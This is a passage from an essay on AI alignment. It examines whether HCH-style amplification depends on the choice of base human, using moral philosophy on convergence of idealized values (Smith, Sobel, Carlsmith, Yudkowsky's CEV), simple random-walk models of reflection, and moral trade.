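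Still, a small model pretending to be a Zen master is hardly comparable to a philosopher who has studied an opponent for years. With unlimited copies and a complete description of Harriet's brain, Hugh could in principle do much better. His copies could calculate her brain's activity step by step, each doing one small piece of arithmetic, and produce her actual answers, including those that Hugh finds baffling. Christiano's 2012 proposal also allowed for emulations of other people.

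However good the imitation is, Hugh decides which argument wins. The copy at the top reads the argument that the deceived wife was not harmed and decides whether to accept it. He may be persuaded, particularly if Harriet exposes a conflict among his beliefs. But if he thinks intuitions about cases are strong evidence and she doesn't, he will settle the matter by his own standard.

### Several people in one tree

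A designer could instead give Harriet's copies some of the positions in the tree. Their placement would then matter a great deal. If Hugh is at the top and Harriet's copies are below him, he chooses how to divide the question and they judge the cases. He may conclude that breaking the promise is fine if he trusts what they say, but if he is suspicious, he can ignore their replies or ask something else.

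To avoid favouring either of them, the designer could add a third person, Henry, and have all three vote at every position. Suppose they agree that breaking the promise is wrong if it harms the friend, or if it can be wrong without harming anybody, and that otherwise it is fine. Their views are as follows:

| | Can breaking it harm the friend? | Can it be wrong if it harms nobody? | Is it wrong? |
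|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harriet | No | No | No |
| Henry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If they vote on the two sub-questions, both answers passed to the top are no, so the result is that breaking the promise is fine. If they vote only on the final question, the result is that breaking it is wrong. Political philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The designer determines the answer by choosing which questions they vote on, even though nobody in the example is confused or changes their mind.

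Perhaps those consulted should talk to each other first, as strong HCH would allow. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies. This is some evidence that a different perspective helps correct mistakes. But mixed teams that discussed a question scored about one percentage point lower than a simple vote among the same models.

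In Ko and Geiping's study, different models that talked to each other ended up 24% closer together on average than when each talked to its own copies. The figure ranged from 68% for one pair to slightly below zero for another, so some pairs hardly influenced each other. On average, Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while GPT-4.1 nano moved two-thirds of the way. Nothing in the study suggests that Claude Haiku moved less because it had better arguments. A shared tree might likewise end up closest to the views of the most stubborn base human.

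Strong HCH would add a further problem because it lets Hugh rewind conversations. He could try a thousand ways of putting his case to Harriet and report only the one that convinced her, and she would not remember the other 999. Harriet could do the same to him, so the outcome might depend on which of them got to ask the questions.

### Separate trees

Running a separate HCH for each person prevents them from influencing each other, which makes agreement between them more informative. Suppose Hugh's and Harriet's trees are each right five times out of six, and the designer considers yes and no equally likely before seeing any answers. If the trees' errors are independent and they agree, the odds that they are right are 25:1. If two runs of Hugh's tree agree, and their errors correlate at 0.6, the odds are only 7:1.

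For the same reason, a designer who can make only twelve runs should usually spread them across people. If r = 0.6 and people's errors are independent, twelve runs on one person leave an error variance of 0.63s², and four runs on each of three people leave 0.23s². One run on each of twelve people leaves the least, 0.08s², but the designer then can't separate the effects of person and path.

When the trees disagree, counting copies would be a mistake. Barnett describes millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, and one person, Dawn, who judges it by how it moves its head. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an observer should consider both equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. Likewise, a million copies of Hugh shouldn't outvote Harriet. Nine philosophers with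 the same teacher shouldn't count as nine either, but a majority vote among separate trees would count them that way, which gives a lot of power to whoever selects the panel.

The designer could read the reports from both trees and choose the better argument. But then she is judging by her own standards, and has in effect become the base human at the top of a larger tree, with Hugh and Harriet below her. To put off using her own judgment, she could give each tree the other's report and run both again. Hugh and Harriet might now agree, or they might persuade each other and swap sides. If neither changes their mind, the reports should at least show her which sub-question divides them, which in this case is whether anything can harm a person who never finds out about it. She can then answer it herself, or accept that she has two answers.

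## Do people's values converge under ideal reflection, and does it matter if they do not?

Whether it matters that two people's HCHs give different answers depends on the question. If Hugh's HCH answers that White can force a win at chess and Harriet's answers that White can't, one of them is wrong. But if the question is which ice cream the base human would enjoy most, the designer wants the answer to depend on the person. Hugh's copies may answer chocolate and Harriet's vanilla, and both may be right.

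Philosophers disagree about which of these cases moral questions resemble. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so either Hugh or Harriet is wrong about the secret promise. Subjectivists think that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's attitudes. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a popular version of this view, idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would value it after some process of idealization. If HCH is the right process, Hugh's answer is correct for Hugh and Harriet's for Harriet.

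People can still be wrong about their own values on this view. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot that aliens built. If Alfred knew this, he would no longer care about Doggo in the same way. Most questions about value have factual questions of this kind somewhere in their tree. If Hugh's optimism leads his copies to believe something false about what a policy would do, their verdict on the policy may be wrong even as an account of what Hugh values.

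Subjectivism also doesn't make differences between one person's runs acceptable. If Hugh's copies condemn breaking the promise when he words the question one way and permit it when he words it another, HCH has not identified anything that counts as Hugh's view.

### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that normative reasons (considerations that really count in favour of an action) exist only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He also thought we could be fairly confident that they would. Sobel rejects both claims in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999).

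Smith's fully rational agents have no false beliefs and all relevant true beliefs. They also deliberate correctly, which includes using their imagination, choosing effective means to their ends and trying to make their desires coherent. Smith does not stipulate what they end up wanting, so it would be a substantial discovery if they all wanted the same things.

Smith's version of convergence allows for differences in taste. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. He treats such preferences as part of a person's circumstances and claims only that fully rational agents would want the same thing for themselves in the same circumstances.

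Sobel objects that this doesn't work for ideals. He borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants to avoid being cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. For Smith's kind of convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes, and then agree on all their ideals. If Harriet treats her view of secret promises as a taste, she can accept that somebody with Hugh's convictions should keep them, but if she treats it as an ideal, she will deny that even Hugh has a reason to.

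Smith gave two arguments that reasons require convergence. The first was that without convergence, people who argue about reasons would be talking about different things, since Hugh would mean reasons for Hugh and Harriet would mean reasons for Harriet. Sobel replies that they can both talk about Hugh's reasons. Smith's second argument was that desires we merely happen to have are too arbitrary to give us reasons. Sobel thinks a liking for chocolate is arbitrary in this way and still gives a person a reason to choose chocolate. He also finds it hard to believe that nobody would have a reason to avoid pain if some rational agent somewhere had different desires.

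Sobel's first reply suggests a way to make some questions about values independent of the base human. "What would Hugh value after reflection?" is a question about Hugh, and Harriet's copies could try to answer it if they knew enough about him. If her HCH and his gave different answers, at least one would be wrong. A designer who wants an AI to serve Hugh therefore doesn't have to use him as the base human, though he is probably best placed to know how he would react to an argument.

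Smith's confidence that rational agents would converge rested mainly on history. He said that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people have resolved disputes that once seemed as deadlocked as today's. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* labels this the Historical Thesis. Sobel replies that much of the agreement came from factual errors, religious authority, a shared upbringing or the weakness of those who might have objected. History would support Smith only if it contained cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning.

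This is a fair objection to a claim about all possible rational agents, but the designer will choose a human being, probably one with a fairly ordinary upbringing, so convergence among such people would be enough for her. Smith has since said, in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), that his old account of what makes our basic desires open to criticism was wrong, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

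The philosopher Sharon Street denies that reason alone would lead everyone to the same values. She thinks a person's reasons depend on the values that person happens to start with. On her view, an ideally coherent Caligula who enjoys torture and has no conflicting values would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Human beings do have many reasons in common, which Street attributes to their shared human nature and similar circumstances. If she is right, Hugh and Harriet could agree about a great deal and still disagree about secret promises.

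The philosopher David Lewis (1989) proposes in *Dispositional theories of value* that, roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks who "we" are, and the answer determines how much convergence we need. If "we" means all of humanity, keeping secret promises may not be a value because of a few people like Harriet. If "we" means a smaller population whose members would agree, it can be a value for Hugh's population but not for hers. We could guarantee agreement between people by shrinking the population to Hugh alone, but then he and Harriet would no longer be disagreeing when they argued about values, and we would still need his own runs to agree.

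### Which ideal version of Hugh?

Carlsmith found idealizing subjectivism attractive, but came to doubt that anyone has a single ideal self whose values settle what is valuable for them. He imagines a robot called Clippy with a slot in its design that contains the instruction to maximize paperclips. We could make Clippy much more intelligent and check that the instruction stayed the same. Human beings have no such slot. Their desires, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. On this view, a person's values just are whatever the idealization procedure produces, so we can't test the procedure by checking whether it gets them right.

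So we need some other way to choose the procedure. The most natural choice is to give Hugh all the relevant information. Carlsmith suspects that nobody could hold so much information without becoming a very strange creature, and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that probably aren't conscious, and he can't explain his reasons to the present Joe. Galaxy Joe also says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It is hard to know whether he has discovered something precious or his values have become alien to the present Joe's.

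HCH reduces this problem because every copy is an ordinary human. Carlsmith says he would trust a "ghost" of himself who had unlimited time and could travel anywhere but was not much more intelligent than he is, partly because he can imagine what such a person would be like. But a tree with billions of copies might still reach a conclusion that Hugh, at the top, finds as baffling as galaxy Joe's.

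Even complete information would not tell Hugh how to resolve conflicts among his values. He might know everything about his dead friend and still not know whether to give more weight to his intuition or to a simple theory that conflicts with it. Carlsmith considers Nick Beckstead's suggestion that people use whatever standards work in subjects like physics, where we can check the answers. But if simplicity is a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple, that is no reason to rely on it where there is no independent truth to find.

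Path dependence makes the choice of idealization harder. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to them would regard it as brainwashing, but would be glad to have read it afterwards. An idealization that excludes the novel favors the altruist's view before reading it. An idealization that includes the novel may still give different results depending on what the person reads first.

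Perhaps Hugh should decide for himself which procedure to use. But he may be as torn about procedures as he is about promises. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it using the best method. If Hugh's choice depends on the weather or on what he had for breakfast, his answer about which choice best represents him may depend on them too. He could also choose badly. Some people would favour a procedure that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned much. And if we treat his choice as final, his opinions about procedures can overrule everything else he cares about and can't be overruled themselves.

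We might instead look for a procedure that Hugh would endorse after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed Hugh into caring only about paperclips, he would be grateful, because it led him to pursue paperclips. So if Hugh's copies conclude that HCH was the right way to find out what he values, and Harriet's copies conclude the same about hers, this is little evidence that either group is right.

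Adding more checks leads to a regress. Carlsmith imagines someone defining value as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years' thought, provided that ten more copies had spent a thousand years approving each step. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. HCH removes one arbitrary choice by putting no limit on the number of copies, but somebody still has to decide how long each copy gets, such as fifteen minutes or a day.

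Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, however ideal the process that produced it. Hugh could likewise treat a report from HCH as advice he is free to reject, but an AI that acted on the report directly would give him no chance to reject it.

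Carlsmith gives reasons to expect different reflection procedures to diverge somewhat, but he doesn't estimate how much. He allows that a wide range of them might lead to similar conclusions, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter.

### One small step at a time

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" fails as a definition of goodness, but thought it a useful heuristic for people who are too busy fending off catastrophes or competing with one another to work out what is good. They can try to construct a version of themselves that they would trust more, for example by removing the risk of extinction, and let that version decide how to continue. To avoid accepting just any procedure that endorses itself, they can take "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The brainwasher would then need the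 present Hugh to approve the first step.

Small steps make a sudden takeover less likely, but they can still add up to a large change. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of leading somewhere that today's Hugh would accept if he fully understood it. If the risks are independent, there is only about a 37% chance that he would accept all of the first hundred steps, even though Hugh approved each one just before taking it. The first step can also affect which steps he approves later. Hugh might be equally happy to start with a year with his philosophy books or a year with his old friends, and each of the resulting Hughs might approve a different second step. Christiano expects the heuristic to lose its value once a few steps have fixed the most urgent problems, leaving hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best.

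He also remarked that a human being doesn't seem to be a single coherent entity. Different processes could balance a person's conflicting desires differently, much as a group's early decisions can change who has power over later ones. The year with books might strengthen Hugh's love of simple theories, and the year with friends might strengthen his loyalty. Whichever grew stronger would then have more influence over what he did next.

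If Christiano is right, whether one person's values converge depends partly on whether that person's conflicting desires come to agree, and we can't assume they will any more than we can assume that Hugh and Harriet will agree. HCH does keep the balance of desires steady in one respect, because every copy starts with the same mixture. But that mixture depends on when the designer copied the person. If Hugh had just been to a friend's funeral, loyalty might be unusually strong in all of his copies.

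### Reflection as a random walk

In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill doubt that people with advanced AI to help them think would come to agree about what makes the future good. They accept that people already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but point out that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences can both support better hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second might consider a disaster.

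Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people agree partly because they have done so little moral reflection. They picture reflection as an "at least partially random walk" through a space of possible views. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but if they each walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

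A simple model shows what this picture implies for HCH. Let x be a person's position on some scale, such as how wrong they think it is to break a secret promise. Each step of reflection moves them by a random amount e, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1:

new x = x + e

After n steps, the typical distance from the starting point is √n, so four times as much reflection doubles the spread. The spread grows much more slowly than in the analogy, where people walk in straight lines and the distance between them is proportional to how far they have walked. A hundred miles is about 16,000 times as far as ten metres, but random walkers who went that far would be only about 127 times as far apart. Still, without something to hold them back, they would keep spreading out forever.

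Now suppose that something pulls people towards a point m, closing 1% of the remaining gap at each step:

new x = x + 0.01(m − x) + e

The random steps continue, but the spread they cause stays below about 7.1 however long people reflect. The pull also gradually removes the effect of where they started. The point m could be the same for everyone, perhaps because the arguments for one view are better. Or each person could have their own m, which their temperament or deepest commitments keep drawing them back to.

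The spread might also stop growing because the steps get smaller. If the second argument Hugh hears moves him half as far as the first, the third a third as far, and so on, all the random steps together will add a spread of only about 1.3 times the size of the first step.

The table gives the results for a group whose starting positions have a standard deviation of 10. Where each person has their own pull, that pull is towards their starting position. The last two columns show how much of the variance is between people.

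| How reflection works | Spread across people after 10,000 steps | Spread across one person's runs after 10,000 steps | Between-person share after 100 steps | Between-person share after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps, no pull | 100.5 | 100 | 50% | 1% |
| Random steps, same pull for everyone | 7.1 | 7.1 | 24% | 0% |
| Random steps, own pull for each person | 12.3 | 7.1 | 70% | 67% |
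| Shrinking steps, no pull | 10.1 | 1.3 | 98% | 98% |

If reflection is a pure random walk, Hugh and Harriet will probably end up far apart, but so will two runs of Hugh. After 10,000 steps, it hardly matters whether the designer chose Hugh or Harriet. The random walk is therefore a good argument against convergence but a poor one for thinking that HCH's answer depends on the base human. For that, the differences between people have to last, either because each person keeps being drawn back toward their own views, or because arguments stop persuading people before moving them far from where they began.

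HCH seems likely to pull Hugh's reflection toward his present convictions, since every new copy starts with them. But copies also rely on the answers other copies pass up to them, and a mistake or an odd choice in those answers could lead them far from anything Hugh now believes.

### "Free parameters"

Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument against convergence, which applies if moral realism is false. They argue that ethics would then have many "free parameters", questions that neither the facts nor logic can settle. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. To agree on the best future, they would also have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences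 for this agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an enormous haystack.

People can reflect in different ways. They have to decide how much weight to give to intuitions and how much to simplicity, which arguments to accept, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. In simulations of reflective equilibrium, the amount of agreement varied with such choices.

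Even a small chance of disagreement on each question can make complete agreement unlikely. If Hugh and Harriet had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would agree on all 20 only 12% of the time. The same is true of two runs of Hugh's reflection if his present attitudes leave the questions open. But Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard. They assume that a future must match a person's values very closely to achieve most of the value that person would consider possible. Hugh and Harriet could disagree about the best possible experience and still agree about whether to break a promise.

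Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs but less likely to act on them, because the truth may be very different from what anyone wants. People might also avoid learning moral facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests. Unwillingness to act matters less in HCH, where Hugh only has to report the right answer. But if he suspects that an argument will show he has a duty to give away his savings, he may prefer not to ask a copy to finish it.

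Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. They think human nature is too weak an influence to bring people to exactly the same view. If something about the world, such as the quality of the arguments, were strong enough to do so, it would probably bring aliens to that view too. This conclusion again depends on how much agreement we need. A shared human nature could easily produce agreement about cruelty without producing agreement about the best use of a galaxy.

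### Unpredictable Fred

Optimists can reply that limited agreement may be all we need. Carlsmith finds it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could, so he may be able to rule out such projects without knowing which of these selves to trust. He also allows that, apart from obvious missteps, the order in which a person reads, learns and reflects might not matter much in the end.

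Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, built a proposal around this sort of limited agreement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes that cohere. The process would include people's influence on one another, because Yudkowsky didn't want it to describe the person you would become if you made all your decisions "alone in a padded cell". HCH is rather like the padded cell, because Hugh consults only copies of himself.

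Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, it is easy to say that he really wants box B. It is much harder to say what code Fred would want a safe AI to have. He would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible future Freds would write different AIs. Yet the present Fred would clearly not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never heard of either.

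Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways in which such a question can be hard:

- Spread is unpredictability in what someone would want. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can predict, his wishes about the banana have spread.
- Muddle is conflict within those wishes. If Fred wouldn't want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one, his wishes are muddled.
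- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would readily accept that he wants box B, but might find the wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.

These terms also apply to Hugh's HCH. If his runs end at different answers, he has spread. If he always rejects whatever answer his copies give him, he is muddled, and his answers will never settle. His conclusion could avoid both problems and still be very distant. If every run ended in praise of galaxy Joe's machines, Hugh would have perfect within-person convergence on a view he couldn't understand.

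Yudkowsky thinks an AI should need less agreement to refrain from something than to do it. An 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand, might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify not destroying the cheesecakes we have. When people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly limits the AI to acting where most people's extrapolated wishes agree, and suggests that nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips.

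A designer could apply this rule to HCH by running HCH many times on many people. She would forbid an action if a sizeable minority of the runs produced strong objections to it, and require it only if nearly all of them favoured it. On the question of the secret promise, she would leave people to decide for themselves. This would make the outcome depend less on any one base human, but it would favour leaving things as they are. If 20 people each had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a useful policy, at least one would object 64% of the time. Doing nothing can be harmful too, so she would need to choose the threshold carefully, and the base humans might disagree about where it should be.

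The stage at which the designer looks for agreement also matters. A contributor to *CEV*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that people's wishes become harder to reconcile the further we extrapolate them, and recommends combining their present wishes first and extrapolating afterwards. In the random-walk model without a pull, this advice would produce more agreement. But if good arguments pull everyone towards the same view, combining wishes early would preserve mistakes that people would otherwise have given up.

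Yudkowsky left open how far the process would converge. Different ways of defining what people would want might each lead to a different stable result, or they might all lead to essentially the same one. He thought people share a good deal of emotional psychology without noticing it, because it is in the background of every human conversation. But he thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find.

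### Compromise instead of agreement

People who never agree can still make deals. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such deals the most likely way to reach a very good future, and they call deals made for moral reasons "moral trade". In their example, Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

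The gains can be very large if people want different kinds of things. Suppose Hugh and Harriet have to divide 1,000 planets. Hugh wants one peaceful planet where people keep their promises, and doesn't care about the rest. Harriet wants as many planets as possible to be full of pleasant experiences. If they split the planets equally, Hugh gets everything he wants and Harriet gets half of what she wants. If Hugh takes one planet and leaves her 999, he loses nothing and she gets 99.9% of what she wants, so convergence would hardly have improved the outcome.

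If Hugh also wanted as many planets as possible, but for a different purpose, they would both have much less to gain. Each would get about half, unless they found a use that satisfied both. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society whose members have both. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two people who both think worship is supremely important, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

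Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could destroy much of the value of the future even if only a few are carried out, particularly if bad outcomes count for more than good ones. They also point out that what people get from a bargain depends on how much power they start with and on what happens if they fail to agree. A designer who builds a panel of base humans decides both, and the resulting bargain may give no weight to a view that nobody on the panel holds.

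Hugh could use compromise to handle disagreement among his own runs. If half of them favour loyalty and half favour simple theories, he might let representatives of each half bargain over what to do. But he would need rules for the bargaining, and his runs might disagree about those too. Yudkowsky had a related worry. He would accept compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for changing rules, because people who had to compromise on how to end compromise would find it almost impossible to end.

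Compromise is also no substitute for the truth on questions that have one right answer. Suppose Hugh's HCH concludes that digital minds can suffer, and Harriet's concludes that they can't. Hugh and Harriet might agree to protect half of all existing digital minds. If Hugh's HCH is right, the other half will go on suffering, and if Harriet's is right, the protection is wasted.
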